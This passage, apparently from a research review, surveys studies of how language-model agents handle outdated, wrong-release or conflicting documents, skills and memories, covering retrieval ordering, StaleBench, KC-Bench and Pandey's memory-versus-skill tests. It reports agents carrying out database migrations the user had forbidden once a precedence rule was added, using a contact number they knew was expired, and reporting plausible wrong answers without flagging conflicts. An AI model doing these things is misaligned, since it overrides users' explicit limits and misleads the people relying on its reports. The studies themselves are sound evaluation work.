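| GPT-4.1-nano | 33.8 | 37.8 | 67.7 |

Documentation raised scores by 3 to 17 percentage points for all ten models whose scores can be compared, even though the search found only about half of the relevant pages. The smallest gains could be due to chance. Weaker models benefited less from the same documentation. Of the ten most common libraries, GPT-4.1 improved on seven, GPT-4.1-mini on five and GPT-4.1-nano on three.

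Error messages helped every model in the table more than the documentation did. This fits the experiments with outdated instruction files, where agents recovered quickly from paths that produced an error. The comparison somewhat favors error messages, though, because each test was written to check the exact behaviour the problem was about, and companies often have no such test.

Results for agents with web search are harder to interpret. GPT-4o solved 49.1% of the problems when it wrote the code directly, but only 23.9–33.5% as an agent that could search the web but not run code. The search results may not be the cause of the drop, because the agent software also changed the prompts and added planning steps. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about the same with and without the agent setup (45.1% alone, 44.1–46.5% as a searching agent). When GPT-4o's agent could also run code, its score rose to 33.2–50.0%,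 depending on the search tool.

*Environment-Aware Code Generation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller gains on a harder test, where code had to work with specific releases of several libraries at once. Retrieval raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 14.63% to 15.22% for writing new code (two more tasks solved out of 335) and from 42.51% to 44.01% for adapting existing code to different releases (five more out of 334).

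Some of the tasks involved deprecated functions, which still work but which the library's developers advise against using. On 82 of these tasks, retrieval raised the number of working solutions that used only current functions from 18 to 20, but the total number of working solutions fell from 25 to 23. Differences of two tasks could easily be chance. Still, the same documentation could look harmful to a team that checks only whether code runs and helpful to a team that also checks for deprecated functions.

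Correct documentation can also mislead a model that copies it too closely. One task required two statistics, skewness and kurtosis, but the model, with retrieved examples in its context, computed the skewness twice. Wu and colleagues think the model was repeating a pattern from the examples.

In both studies, the documentation was supposed to match the installed release. Neither study deliberately gave models pages for the wrong release and compared the results with those from no documentation. Misra and colleagues' index held pages for different releases, so some of the retrieved pages may well have been for the wrong one, but the scores don't separate those cases. The closest measurement is Ahmed and colleagues' poisoning rate for outdated software documents, but their models answered questions in a few sentences and didn't have to write code that ran.

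### When models ignore correct documentation

A model can also fail by not using a correct document. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this using 270 recent changes to Python libraries. Of these changes, 45 replaced a function, 128 modified one, and 97 added one. They asked 11 models, most trained before the changes, to write a short example using the updated function. Each model received a brief description of the change, alone or with the full documentation.

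Adding the documentation raised the share of examples with some attempt to use the update from 74.64% to 92.87%, and the share that ran without crashing from 42.55% to 66.36%. Every prompt described the update, so these figures can't be compared with a no-retrieval baseline. Code that runs may still give a wrong result.

For modified functions, adding the full documentation to the brief description sometimes reduced the number of working examples the models produced. CodeLlama-13B fell from 44 to 17 and GPT-4o mini from 94 to 87. When the prompt also told the models to reason step by step and check their code, CodeLlama-13B produced 77 and GPT-4o mini 96, so the documentation was evidently usable.

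Even with documentation and self-checking, the models did not use the update in 195 of 2,970 attempts, or about 7%. In 82 of the 195, they left out what the update required, and in 32 they used only the old function. GPT-5 mini sorted these failures into types, and its labels matched human labels on 45 of 50 examples.

In one of the failures, GPT-4o mini's prompt included the documentation for `numpy.unique_values`, a function added in NumPy 2.0. The model wrote code that called the older `np.unique` instead and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`. The mistake was harmless because `np.unique` still exists, but it would have mattered if NumPy had removed the old function.

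This under-reliance on correct documents seems to conflict with the over-reliance on outdated medical documents that Ahmed and colleagues found. At least three explanations are possible, and they could all be partly right.

One is that the medical task only required the model to repeat an answer that the document stated in one sentence, while using a documentation page requires it to carry several details into working code. The model can revert to a familiar pattern at any of those details. Modified functions had the lowest rate of use even with documentation (87%), and the most common failure was to call the right function but ignore the change to its arguments.

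Training may also favor the older version in both cases. A model familiar with that version would more easily accept an outdated page and neglect a page about a recent change. Familiarity can't be the full explanation, because GPT-5.5 also accepted Jeripity Venkata's invented statements, which presumably had no support in its training text.

The third explanation is the age of the models. Ashik and colleagues chose models with old training cutoffs, some of them very small. Xu and Wu tested much newer agents, which usually followed an instruction file even when the existing code contradicted it. I'd guess that current models ignore correct documentation less often and so are easier to mislead with documentation for the wrong release.

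If so, telling a model more firmly to follow the documentation is risky. It should help when the page matches the installed release, but the same instruction roughly doubled the poisoning rate for outdated medical documents. Asking the model to check its code against the documentation has a similar weakness, because code can match the page and still fail on the installed release. Running the code on that release is a better check.

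### Learned skills on a changed website

Skills can suffer from version mismatch too, because they record steps that worked in a particular environment. In *SkillShift-Bench*, Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) had web agents learn skills on one version of a website and then tested them on another. The 355 tasks covered GitLab for software projects, Magento for online shops and WordPress for publishing. The GitLab agents, for example, learned on version 12.0.0 and were tested on version 16.0.6. In WordPress, only the visual theme changed. The tasks and the relevant data stayed the same, and the researchers checked that every task could still be done.

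The comparison covered four ways of learning skills. AWM stores written workflows and adds them to the prompt, while the other three store procedures that the agent can call like a tool. In one condition, a pop-up also blocked the page until the agent closed it.

| Method | Success on original site | Success on changed site | Changed site with pop-up | Skill calls per task, changed site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
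| AWM | 50.1% | 41.3% | 16.9% | not applicable |
| ASI | 53.7% | 41.8% | 15.8% | 0.10 |
| SkillWeaver | 35.1% | 17.8% | 9.7% | 1.45 |
| WALT | 46.8% | 41.2% | 19.1% | 0.08 |

These drops are large, but they don't show that the agents did worse with outdated skills than they would have with none. The main results don't include agents without skills. Those agents might also have done worse on the new layout, and a pop-up would get in the way of any agent.

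The agents also rarely called their skills. With ASI, they made 0.10 calls per task on the changed site, so at most about one task in ten involved a skill. The success rate fell by almost 12 points, so calling outdated skills could not explain the whole drop, even if every call had ruined a task that the agent would otherwise have completed. SkillWeaver's agents called skills far more often and lost about half of their success rate. That suggests more strongly that outdated skills did harm, but SkillWeaver differs from the other methods in many other ways.

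Chen and colleagues found that ASI did slightly worse on Magento with skills learned on the changed site than with its old ones: 35.1% against 36.8% when they altered the look and underlying structure of the pages, and 14.9% against 16.7% when a pop-up appeared. If outdated skills were the main problem, the new ones should have helped. However, this comparison leaves out the changed site without those disturbances, where newly learned skills would be most likely to help.

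Individual runs show more clearly how an old procedure can go wrong. One Magento task asked for the total paid in the last five completed orders. On the original site, the agent opened the list of orders and gave the right total in five steps. On the new version, it reported an out-of-date figure in one action, without opening the relocated order page. In another task, the agent expected a filter to be a drop-down menu, but the researchers had altered the page so that it appeared as a table header. The agent kept trying to select an option from it until it ran out of steps.

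The kind of change affected how easy the failure was to detect. The agent stopped before its step limit in seven of the 13 Magento tasks that succeeded on the original site and failed on the new version. When a pop-up caused the failure, the agent used all its steps in 26 of 29 tasks. A monitoring system could easily flag an agent stuck in a loop, but an agent that stops early with a plausible wrong total looks much like one that has finished the job.

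Chen and colleagues also tested a partial remedy that leaves the skills unchanged. Before each step, the agent considers up to two candidate actions and checks which are possible on the current page. With the ASI skills, this raised average success across all six test conditions from 37.9% to 41.3%, but on the changed site without other disturbances, success rose by only half a percentage point. Such a small gain would be expected if many of the errors there came from actions that were possible but wrong.

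### Skills written for a different agent

*SkillsBench* (2026) found that skills made results worse than having no skills on 13 of 87 tasks, or about 15%. That count doesn't show how much of the harm came from skills written for another version, since a skill can describe the installed software correctly and still be wrong for the agent that uses it.

*Skill Transfer* (November 2026) reports that skills written for a stronger agent lowered a weaker agent's score from 48.0 to 39.5 in one comparison and from 17.1 to 8.6 in another. The second drop was about half of the weaker agent's score.

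A likely reason is that a skill leaves out whatever its intended reader can work out alone. For example, a skill for releasing software might include the step "resolve any database conflicts". A strong agent may know how to do that safely, while a weaker one may try and fail, although it would have chosen a simpler route without the skill. The documentation studies are consistent with this, since GPT-4.1 gained more from the same pages than GPT-4.1-nano did.

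A document or skill can stop matching the environment when somebody upgrades the software or installs an older release. It can also stop matching the agent when somebody changes the model, for example to save money on routine work, even if no document or program has changed. If a skill lists the releases it was written for, a program can compare that list with what is installed before the agent starts, but this check would miss a mismatch caused by a change of model.

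To find out whether the new agent or the new environment caused a failure, a team can test each change separately, running the original agent with the skill in the new environment and the new agent with the skill in the original environment. Each combination also needs runs without the skill, because a weaker model will usually do worse than a stronger one whatever it reads. If the new agent does better without the skill even in the original environment, updating the skill's commands for the latest release won't fix the problem. The team would need to rewrite the skill for that agent or stop loading it.

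## Experiments that retrieve old and new versions together

The experiments described so far mostly supplied one version of a document, which was current, outdated or written for another release. A company's search often returns several versions together, because people add a new page without deleting the old one. The model then has the right answer in its context but still has to pick it out.

In Murshed's example, a search for the cyclist Peter Sagan's team can return both his old team, Bora-Hansgrohe, and his newer one, TotalEnergies. Asking about his team "now" doesn't help the search, because neither stored sentence contains a date.

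### How StaleBench scores a search

The benchmark uses 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as a player's team, a club's coach or a company's owner. The labels come from Wikidata, a public database that records the years in which each fact was true, so the search methods and models tested can't influence them. The "current" value is the one that held in 2020. Software turns each value into a short sentence and adds the sentences to a store in chronological order, with the year in a separate field. Each fact is then tested with one question. Murshed used 424 of the facts to tune the search methods and reported results on the other 468.

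Two of the measures are current@1 and contamination@5. A question scores 1 on current@1 if the first result gives the current value of the right fact. It scores 1 on contamination@5 if the first five results include both a current and an outdated version of that fact. Suppose the search for Sagan's team returns this list:

1. Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies.
2. Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe.
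3. A sentence about a second cyclist.
4. A sentence about a third cyclist.
5. A sentence about a fourth cyclist.

Both scores are 1, because the current team comes first and the old team is also on the list. Other lists give other combinations:

| Five results, in order | current@1 | contamination@5 |
|---|---|---|
| TotalEnergies, Bora-Hansgrohe, three others | 1 | 1 |
| Bora-Hansgrohe, TotalEnergies, three others | 0 | 1 |
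| TotalEnergies, four others | 1 | 0 |
| Bora-Hansgrohe, four others | 0 | 0 |

The last list is the worst of the four, but it has no contamination because nothing on it contradicts the old team. A system can therefore improve its contamination score by leaving out the right answer, so the two measures need to be read together.

### Putting the newest version first

Similarity search ranked the current version first for only 46.4% of questions. The rate fell from 48.2% for facts with two versions to 28.9% for facts with three or more.

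A simple fix is to take the two most similar sentences and put the newer one first. This raised current@1 to 92.5%, but only to 53.3% for facts with three or more versions, since the newest version may not be among the two sentences compared. It also left contamination@5 at 97.4%, because it reordered the five results without removing any.

Murshed then gave the five results to two models, Qwen2.5 14B and GLM-4.6, and asked each the same question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models could not see the years.

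| How the software chose the results | current@1 | contamination@5 | Qwen2.5 14B | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4 | 97.4 | 55.8 | 61.1 |
| Similarity search, re-ranked by date | 92.5 | 97.4 | 32.9 | 67.7 |
| Look-up by name, every version kept | 98.9 | 99.8 | 32.7 | 68.4 |
| Look-up by name, latest version kept | 98.9 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 97.9 |

Re-ranking by date doubled current@1, but Qwen's accuracy fell by 23 points and GLM-4.6's rose by only about 7. Checking only the first search result would have made re-ranking look like a great success.

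Qwen did worse because of the order of the sentences. It tended to repeat whichever version came last. In a separate test with just the two versions, it was right 85.0% of the time when the current one came last and 31.4% when it came first. Search results are usually listed best first, so re-ranking moved the old version closer to the question. Reversing the re-ranked list raised Qwen's accuracy from 32.9% to 70.3%. The order of the two versions made little difference for GLM-4.6 (63.7% against 59.2%).

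The best order for retrieved passages varies by model. *HoH* tested this with pairs of current and outdated Wikipedia passages. Qwen2.5 7B answered 70.0% of questions correctly with the newer passage last and 42.1% with it first. Llama 3.1 70B did better with the newer passage first, answering 90.1% correctly, compared with 75.1% when it was last. If a company tunes the order of its search results for one model, that order may therefore reduce accuracy when the company switches to another.

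The same experiments show that an outdated passage does more harm than irrelevant ones. Llama 3.1 70B was right 92.6% of the time with the current passage and six irrelevant ones, but 83.0% with the current passage and a single outdated one.

### Identical first results, very different answers

The most informative comparison is between the last two rows of the table. Both methods find the name in the question, look up everything stored about that person or organization, and sort it by date. One keeps every version, while the other overwrites the old version with the new one. They returned the same first result for all 468 questions, so their current@1 scores are identical, but accuracy differed by 65.6 points for Qwen and 29.5 points for GLM-4.6.

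Checking only whether the current version appears in the top five results would not reveal the problem either. That measure slightly favors the method that keeps every version, because that method never loses the current one.

Since the first results were the same, the difference must come from the other four. Removing the old versions also made room for sentences about other people, so the old versions may not account for the whole difference. The test with two sentences isolates their effect better. Qwen was right 99.1% of the time with the current sentence alone, and adding one outdated sentence cut that to between 31.4% and 85.0%, depending on the order. GLM-4.6 fell from 98.7% to about 60%.

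Showing the year beside each sentence nearly closed the gap. Qwen scored 98.3% with either method, and GLM-4.6 scored 95.7% with every version and 97.2% with only the latest. With every version retrieved, a model could read both the old and new rules and pick the later year. Ahmed and colleagues found that dates alone rarely stopped a model from following an old document, but their models saw only that document and had to remember that the rule had changed.

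Dates may help less with longer text or smaller models. *HoH* included the date of each passage's last change in its prompts and instructed the models to prefer the newest information, but Qwen2.5 7B still scored only 42.1% in the worse order.

Re-ranking by date also requires accurate dates. When Murshed shuffled the dates, the current@1 score fell from 92.5% to 48.4%, about the same as without re-ranking. Ahmed and colleagues tested re-ranking by relevance and recency with one current and two outdated documents per question. It cut the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate but helped little when they were missing, and wrong dates could favor the outdated documents. Even an accurate date settles a conflict only if the later document has the authority to replace the earlier one.

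### Why old versions stay in the store

Keeping only the latest version works very well in these tests, but the software has to recognize when two sentences are about the same fact. That was easy when every sentence used a person's full name. Murshed also tested short forms, such as "Ebrard" for the Mexican politician Marcelo Ebrard. The current@1 score for overwriting based on exact names then fell from 97.2% to 16.9%, because the software stored new sentences without finding the old ones to replace. Company documents probably have this problem too, since one page may use a system's official name and another its nickname.

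Overwriting can also remove the current version, because it keeps whichever report arrived last, even if that report is outdated. When this happened to a tenth of the facts, current@1 fell from 97.2% to 87.5%. Contamination stayed at zero because the store held only the outdated version of those facts.

Products designed to manage an agent's memory don't reliably solve this. On a sample of 150 facts, Graphiti correctly marked most superseded entries as no longer valid, but its default search returned them anyway. Qwen answered 59.3% of questions correctly from those results and 89.3% when Murshed put the valid entries first. A recent release of another product, Mem0, only added memories when new statements came in and ended up with 857 memories from 329 sentences. With both products, about 95% of searches returned old and new versions together.

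### Mixed versions against no retrieval

All these losses are relative to a clean store. The next table compares the mixtures with each model's no-retrieval baseline, or closed-book score. It shows the percentage of correct answers without dates:

| What the model received | Qwen2.5 14B | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (closed book) | 8.8 | 24.4 |
| Current version only | 99.1 | 98.7 |
| Outdated version, then current | 85.0 | 63.7 |
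| Current version, then outdated | 31.4 | 59.2 |
| Current version between two outdated ones (42 facts) | 26.2 | 40.5 |
| Outdated version only | 0.0 | 0.0 |

No mixture of old and new versions brought either model below its closed-book score. With the worst mixture in the table, Qwen still gave about three times as many correct answers as it did without the store, although that row covers only the 42 facts with two outdated values. Only retrieving the outdated version on its own lowered scores below closed-book. Both models then lost all the correct answers they had given without the store, about 41 for Qwen and 114 for GLM-4.6, which is a poisoning rate of 100%.

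This result depends on the low baselines. GLM-4.6 scored around 60% with one old and one new version, so a model that reacted in the same way but could already score 80% without the store would score lower with it.

The closed-book scores are probably also too low, because the questions ask about the "current" team or employer but the benchmark accepts only the answer for 2020. A model that correctly names someone's 2024 team gets no credit.

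Accuracy also does not measure the harm from acting on wrong answers. Qwen's accuracy was 32.7% with every version kept. If an agent acted on all of these answers when it would otherwise have asked a person, its average score would be 0.327 − 0.673L, using the earlier score of 1 for a right action and −L for a wrong one. Always asking scores zero, so acting is worse once a wrong action loses more than about half of what a right one gains. An agent that could safely ask for help might therefore do better without this store, even though the store gives it more correct answers.

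### When the model has the update and still gets it wrong

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where retrieval succeeds. It uses a list of 455 numbered statements, in which a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one about the same fact. Many of the updates are deliberately false. For example, an early statement correctly names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, but a later one names Thomas Kyd, so the test counts Kyd as the right answer.

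In the main experiment, each of 74 questions came with four statements. One condition used the latest version and three unrelated statements, and the other replaced one of the unrelated statements with the outdated version. The prompt limited the models to these statements, with a note that higher numbers meant newer statements.

| Model | Latest version and three unrelated | Latest, outdated and two unrelated |
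|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74 of 74 | 33 of 74 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74 of 74 | 65 of 74 |

In all 50 new errors, the model gave the outdated answer. The amount of text was almost the same in both conditions, so the outdated statement itself caused the errors. The newer model was much more resistant, but it still made nine errors that it did not make without the outdated statement.

When the search returned about 34 statements instead of about four, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 45% to 32% over all 100 questions, and from 25.7% to 12.2% on the 74 questions with an outdated version. The smaller set of results already included both versions, so the extra statements apparently made it harder for the model to choose between them.

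These mixtures did not fall below no retrieval either, but that means very little here because the updates were made up. Without any statements, Qwen2.5 7B answered none of the 74 questions "correctly", since it had no way to know expected answers such as Thomas Kyd. The model's training also favored the old answers, and Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate the effect of an outdated statement from that of a familiar one. The closest real case is a well-known public rule that has just changed, where the old page matches the model's memory and the new page contradicts both.

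### Corrections placed beside an old text

*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (Shepard, 2026) tested an outdated document together with a shorter correction. A precomputed memory is a model's saved internal state after reading a text, which lets it answer many questions without rereading the text. Rebuilding the memory after every change takes a lot of computation, which is a reason to keep the old memory and add corrections beside it.

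Each test paired a text of about 6,000 tokens, containing one outdated fact, with a one-sentence correction. Most questions required the model, Llama 3.1 8B, to combine two facts. In an invented example, the text says that Bob works in the Leeds office and that Ana manages the York office. The correction says that Bob has moved to York, and the question is who manages Bob's office.

When given a single correction, the model used it on only 34% of these questions. The result was almost the same whether the model read the old text afresh or used the saved state, so ordinary retrieved pages are likely to cause the same problem. When the correction was one of 512 updates, all pasted into the context, the model used it on 9% of questions. The rate fell much less when the other updates were replaced with the same amount of text that revised nothing. With 512 updates in the store and a search that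 always ranked the right correction first, the model still used it on only 23.5% of questions.

Questions that needed a single fact were easier. The model used the correction on about 63% of them when the correction was the only update and about 80% when it came with 31 others. It isn't clear why the extra updates helped.

These percentages can't be compared with the accuracy figures from other studies. Shepard kept only questions that the model got right with the corrected text and wrong with the outdated one, so the score without a correction is zero by design. The main results also don't include the model's answers without any text, so they can't show whether giving it the old text and its correction was worse than giving it no text.

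The wording of the correction mattered far more than how it reached the model. The realistic corrections stated the new fact in ordinary prose. When a correction also named the question it answered, the model used it 92.9% of the time. Adding a label such as "verified current finding" without naming the question helped very little, and the model used those corrections 10.6% of the time.

This suggests an easy way to improve company documents. A notice that reads "The answer to 'What is the refund limit?' is now $200" may work much better than a general announcement of a revised refund policy. But the model followed the wording without checking whether the correction was true. When Shepard named the question and supplied a false answer, the model adopted it 87.7% of the time. If no one removes the notice about the $200 limit when the limit changes again, it could be just as persuasive as when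 it was correct.

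## How models weigh authority against freshness

In the tests with mixed versions, the later of two similar statements was always right. In a company, the later document is often also the less official one. Suppose a customer wants a $180 refund, and a support agent's search returns three documents:

- A policy that the finance department approved last year lets agents refund up to $100 without asking a manager.
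- A chat message from yesterday reads "refund limit is $250 now".
- An undated wiki page gives the limit as $100.

A "newest wins" rule picks $250. "Most official wins" picks $100, and so does "majority wins", by two to one. Which rule is right depends on what happened outside the documents:

| What happened | Right limit | Newest wins | Most official wins | Majority wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance raised the limit yesterday and hasn't updated the policy file | $250 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
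| A colleague mistook a proposal for a decision | $100 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Finance raised the limit for business customers only | Depends on the customer | Wrong for consumers | Wrong for businesses | Wrong for businesses |

The documents are identical in all three rows, so no rule based on their dates, ranks and number can be right every time, and reading them more carefully doesn't help. The agent needs another fact, such as who sent the message.

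The majority is also weaker evidence than it looks, because whoever wrote the wiki page may have copied the figure from the policy. Reindexing the wiki page could also make it appear to be the newest document. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) warns against treating the order in which documents arrive as evidence that something changed, and against trusting a document just because it is labeled a correction in its own text, since an obsolete document can have the same label.

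The first row of the table is realistic. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) includes a workspace where people post corrections in Slack and in revised documents while the matching Notion records remain out of date. One revised memo changes an interview count from 43 to 34 and adds a row with a count of 23, but Notion still shows 32. When asked for the count in the added row, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 34 instead of 23. Choosing the right document would not have prevented this mistake, because the memo contained both numbers.

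### What models respond to

Models respond to signs of authority. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that differed in one detail about an invented person, product or organization, and measured how much the models' answers shifted when each table had a named source. In 11 of the 13 models, answers shifted toward the table attributed to either a government agency or a newspaper when the other was attributed to a private individual or a social media user.

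This preference reversed when the same social media user's table appeared twice. The models then favored it over the government's, an average shift of 30 percentage points. Naming two users above a single copy of the table produced a shift of only about 6 points, so the models responded more to repeated text than to the number of sources. Similarly, a wiki page that copies an old policy word for word could make a model more likely to follow the old rule.

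A document's formal appearance can influence an agent more than the authority of its source, and a policy keeps that appearance after it expires. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), research agents adopted misleading claims 61.0% of the time when the source had high authority and 46.2% when it had low authority. The gap was larger between claims presented as papers (61.0%) and those presented as posts (37.5%).

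Dates influence models too. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) added made-up publication dates to passages without changing the text, and all seven models it tested ranked passages with newer dates higher. The "most current" label that raised Qwen-7B's poisoning rate is a similar cue.

Models can even follow a date that gives no information about the content. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with its revision time and collection date. In one example, the older version lists a hockey player with the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one with the Boston Bruins. The question asks for his team on July 16, 2025. In one condition, the collection date was July 16 for the newer version and July 17 for the older one. The other condition swapped these dates.

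Swapping the collection dates cut the accuracy of five open models by 38 to 51 points. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%, although the text and revision times hadn't changed. In a smaller test, accuracy still fell by 38 to 51 points when the models were told not to choose by collection date. The effect was much smaller when both collection dates were far from the date in the question. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed only small effects, so this weakness may matter less with the strongest models.

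*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison of freshness with reliability. The researchers gave seven small open models a series of numbers and a written summary that pointed to opposite predictions. In one test, one source was more recent, and in another, one source was visibly unreliable, with half its numbers missing or a note that its observations were incomplete. Most models followed the more recent source in the first test more consistently than they followed the more reliable source in the second.

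No published experiment appears to vary a document's source and its date independently, so whether a model would prefer last year's policy or yesterday's chat message hasn't been measured. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested 2,304 combinations of source features, including whether advice came from a senior partner or a peer, but did not vary the sources' dates. Comparing the separately measured effects of authority and freshness can't show which matters more, because the studies used different tasks and measures.

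These studies mainly show which document a model follows, not whether it would have done better without either document. Oh and colleagues also asked questions without documents, but they used the answers to study how sensitivity to the dates varies.

### Agents with conflicting records

Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KC-Bench*, tested whether agents notice a conflict before they act on it. A language model plays the user, and the agent works with tools and a simulated database. The 238 tasks have three levels:

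- **World knowledge (71 tasks):** The user asks for something based on a false belief, such as the import tariff on sushi as a Korean food.
- **Inconsistent input (93 tasks):** A shopper gives an email address that matches an account and a name that doesn't.
- **Conflicting sources (74 tasks):** A personal assistant finds an expired and a current record for the same contact, and the user asks for the expired one.

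An agent succeeds only if it explicitly detects the conflict and doesn't reveal or change protected data. A language model grades each run, and people check the grades. The table shows the checked success rates.

| Model | World knowledge | Inconsistent input | Conflicting sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 40.9% | 50.5% | 62.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.0% | 50.5% | 79.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.1% | 73.1% | 56.8% |
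| GLM-4.5-Air | 38.0% | 46.2% | 33.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.5% | 11.8% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.7% | 19.4% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18.3% | 65.2% | 69.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53.5% | 62.0% | 65.8% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.6% | 38.0% | 67.1% |

No model did well at every level, and success at one level is a weak predictor of success at the others. Gemini 3 Flash was the best at handling conflicting records and the worst at correcting false beliefs.

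In one of the personal assistant tasks, the database marked a phone number as "Not in Use". Some models, including GPT-5.1, identified the number as expired but used it anyway once the user insisted. The user is a third kind of authority here, and the most recent. Deferring to the user makes sense if they might know something that isn't in the database, but the agent had evidence that the number was no longer in use.

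These scores probably measure how well models notice conflicts more than how they weigh sources. In the phone example, the old record was clearly marked, so the agent didn't have to judge which record to trust. An agent that used the right number without mentioning the conflict would apparently fail, because success requires explicit detection. Lyu and colleagues ran each task once and report no scores for the same tasks without a conflict, so some failures may have other causes. None of the nine models is among the strongest of late 2026.

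### A user's memory against a company's procedure

*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) uses 52 scenarios in which a stored memory about the user conflicts with a skill. Neither source counts as correct, so the paper measures bias instead of accuracy. In one scenario, the memory records that all of the user's deployments this quarter went to `api.legacy.com`, while the skill requires `api.v2.com`. The user just asks the agent to start the deployment, and the address in the agent's tool call shows which source it followed.

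The scenarios cover facts, output format, procedures and permissions. In a permission conflict, for example, the memory contains a rule against running database migrations without the user's approval, while the skill contains an instruction to run them automatically. Pandey ran each scenario three times per condition. One condition added a rule that skills take absolute precedence over memory. The table shows how often each model followed the skill, first without that rule and then with it.

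| Model | Facts | Format | Procedures | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% → 41% | 39% → 65% | 48% → 36% | 77% → 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% → 87% | 32% → 83% | 84% → 92% | 97% → 97% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 88% → 100% | 87% → 97% | 94% → 100% | 28% → 90% |

Without the rule, the models did not consistently favor either source. Moving the skill closer to the user's request made all three models follow it 6 to 28 points more often on facts and procedures. On format, the same move made both Llama models follow it less often, and Pandey has no explanation for that.

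The sources may not be equal. The skill in the deployment scenario states that the old infrastructure is deprecated, which is a good reason to follow the skill. Some of the apparent bias towards skills on factual questions may therefore be sensible reading.

The permission results are the most worrying. GPT-OSS usually obeyed the user's ban on an action, but one general sentence about precedence, which didn't mention permissions or safety, made it carry out the forbidden action in 90% of cases. A company might add such a rule to settle disagreements about server addresses and unintentionally remove its users' safeguards.

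The agents did not mention the conflict in 89% of the 1,383 runs, and they almost never wrote any text alongside a tool call. The 89% figure may overstate how often agents fail to mention a conflict, because each test was a single exchange and left little room for a later explanation. In Xu and Wu's experiment, by contrast, Claude Code mentioned the conflict in nearly every final reply.

### When no rule can settle the conflict

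*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents 541 cases designed so that the stored information doesn't determine an answer. In 193 of them, the right choice depends on a context that the user hasn't mentioned, as in the third row of the refund table. In another 121, the user keeps changing a habit, and in the remaining 227, sources disagree.

For example, a user asks which documents to gather for an equipment-damage claim. The written policy gives one procedure, but someone has described a verbal exception, and nobody knows whether that person had the authority to grant it. The agent can help the user preserve the evidence and suggest getting the exception confirmed in writing, so it doesn't have to decide whether the exception is valid.

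Yang and colleagues applied a fixed rule to each type of case, using the majority for context, recency for habits and source priority for disagreements. Each rule always produced a single answer and discarded the information that made the case uncertain. Votes in the context cases were often close, with a tie in 28.0% and a margin of at most one in 71.5%.

Such rules predictably do badly on cases built to have no single answer, especially because the scoring rewards calibrated advice and useful questions. The study can't show how common such cases are in a real company. It found that models are better at describing a conflict than at acting on it. Even when given all the relevant memories, the best of five models scored below 15 out of 20, and every model did worst at asking for the missing information.

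Asking is most useful when the answer would change the action and a mistake would be serious. In the refund example, an $80 refund is within both limits and a $300 refund exceeds both, so the agent can handle either without resolving the conflict. For $180, it could refund $100 immediately and ask about the rest. If it must refund either the full $180 or nothing, then under the earlier scoring of right and wrong actions, an agent that is 70% sure of the higher limit should ask if a wrong refund loses more than about 2.3 times what a right one gains.

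When sources conflict, an assistant that only answers questions has the easier option of reporting both versions. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) includes a memo that dates an event to October 28 and a website notice that moves it to October 29. A model that gave only the memo's date scored 0 for recognizing the conflict, while one that reported both dates scored 1.

Yang and colleagues also tested a two-step policy in which the model first chooses whether to commit, give a conditional answer, ask, verify, defer or suggest a reversible trial, and then writes its reply. The model should pick the least cautious option that the evidence justifies, and be more careful when a mistake would do more harm. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4o improved under this policy, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score barely changed.

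### Combining the signals in a formula

Instead of letting one signal decide, a search system can give each a weight. Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, proposes SmartVector, which scores each passage like this:

score = 0.35 × similarity + 0.25 × time + 0.25 × confidence + 0.15 × relations

Similarity is the usual match between the question and the passage. The time score halves every 30 days:

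time = 2^(−age in days / 30)

If the passage has a recorded validity interval and the date falls outside it, the time score is 0.05 instead. Confidence starts at a value that depends on the type of source, such as 0.90 for a policy, 0.75 for a wiki page and 0.30 for a chat message. It halves every 30 days, rises with use and positive feedback, and falls with corrections. The relations score grows with the number of links to other passages, up to 0.3.

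Xu's example compares a new wiki page with a five-day-old Slack message from an intern who had "heard" about a change. The message's confidence is 0.30 × 2^(−5/30), or 0.267.

| Signal | Weight | Wiki page | Slack message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.500 |
| Time | 0.25 | 1.000 | 0.891 |
| Confidence | 0.25 | 0.900 | 0.267 |
| Relations | 0.15 | 0.069 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.704** | **0.464** |

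The paper gives 0.694 for the wiki page, an error that doesn't affect the ranking. But this is an easy case, because the wiki page is both newer and more official.

The refund example is harder. Suppose the policy is 365 days old, the chat message is from yesterday, both have a similarity of 0.6, and neither has any links, use or feedback. The policy's time and confidence scores are then close to zero, so it scores 0.21 and the message scores 0.53. The year-old policy would score lower than the message even with the highest possible confidence and relations scores. At equal similarity, a policy scores below that message once the policy is more than about 17 days old. The formula also gives a policy that is still in force a lower time score than an expired one once the policy in force is about 130 days old.

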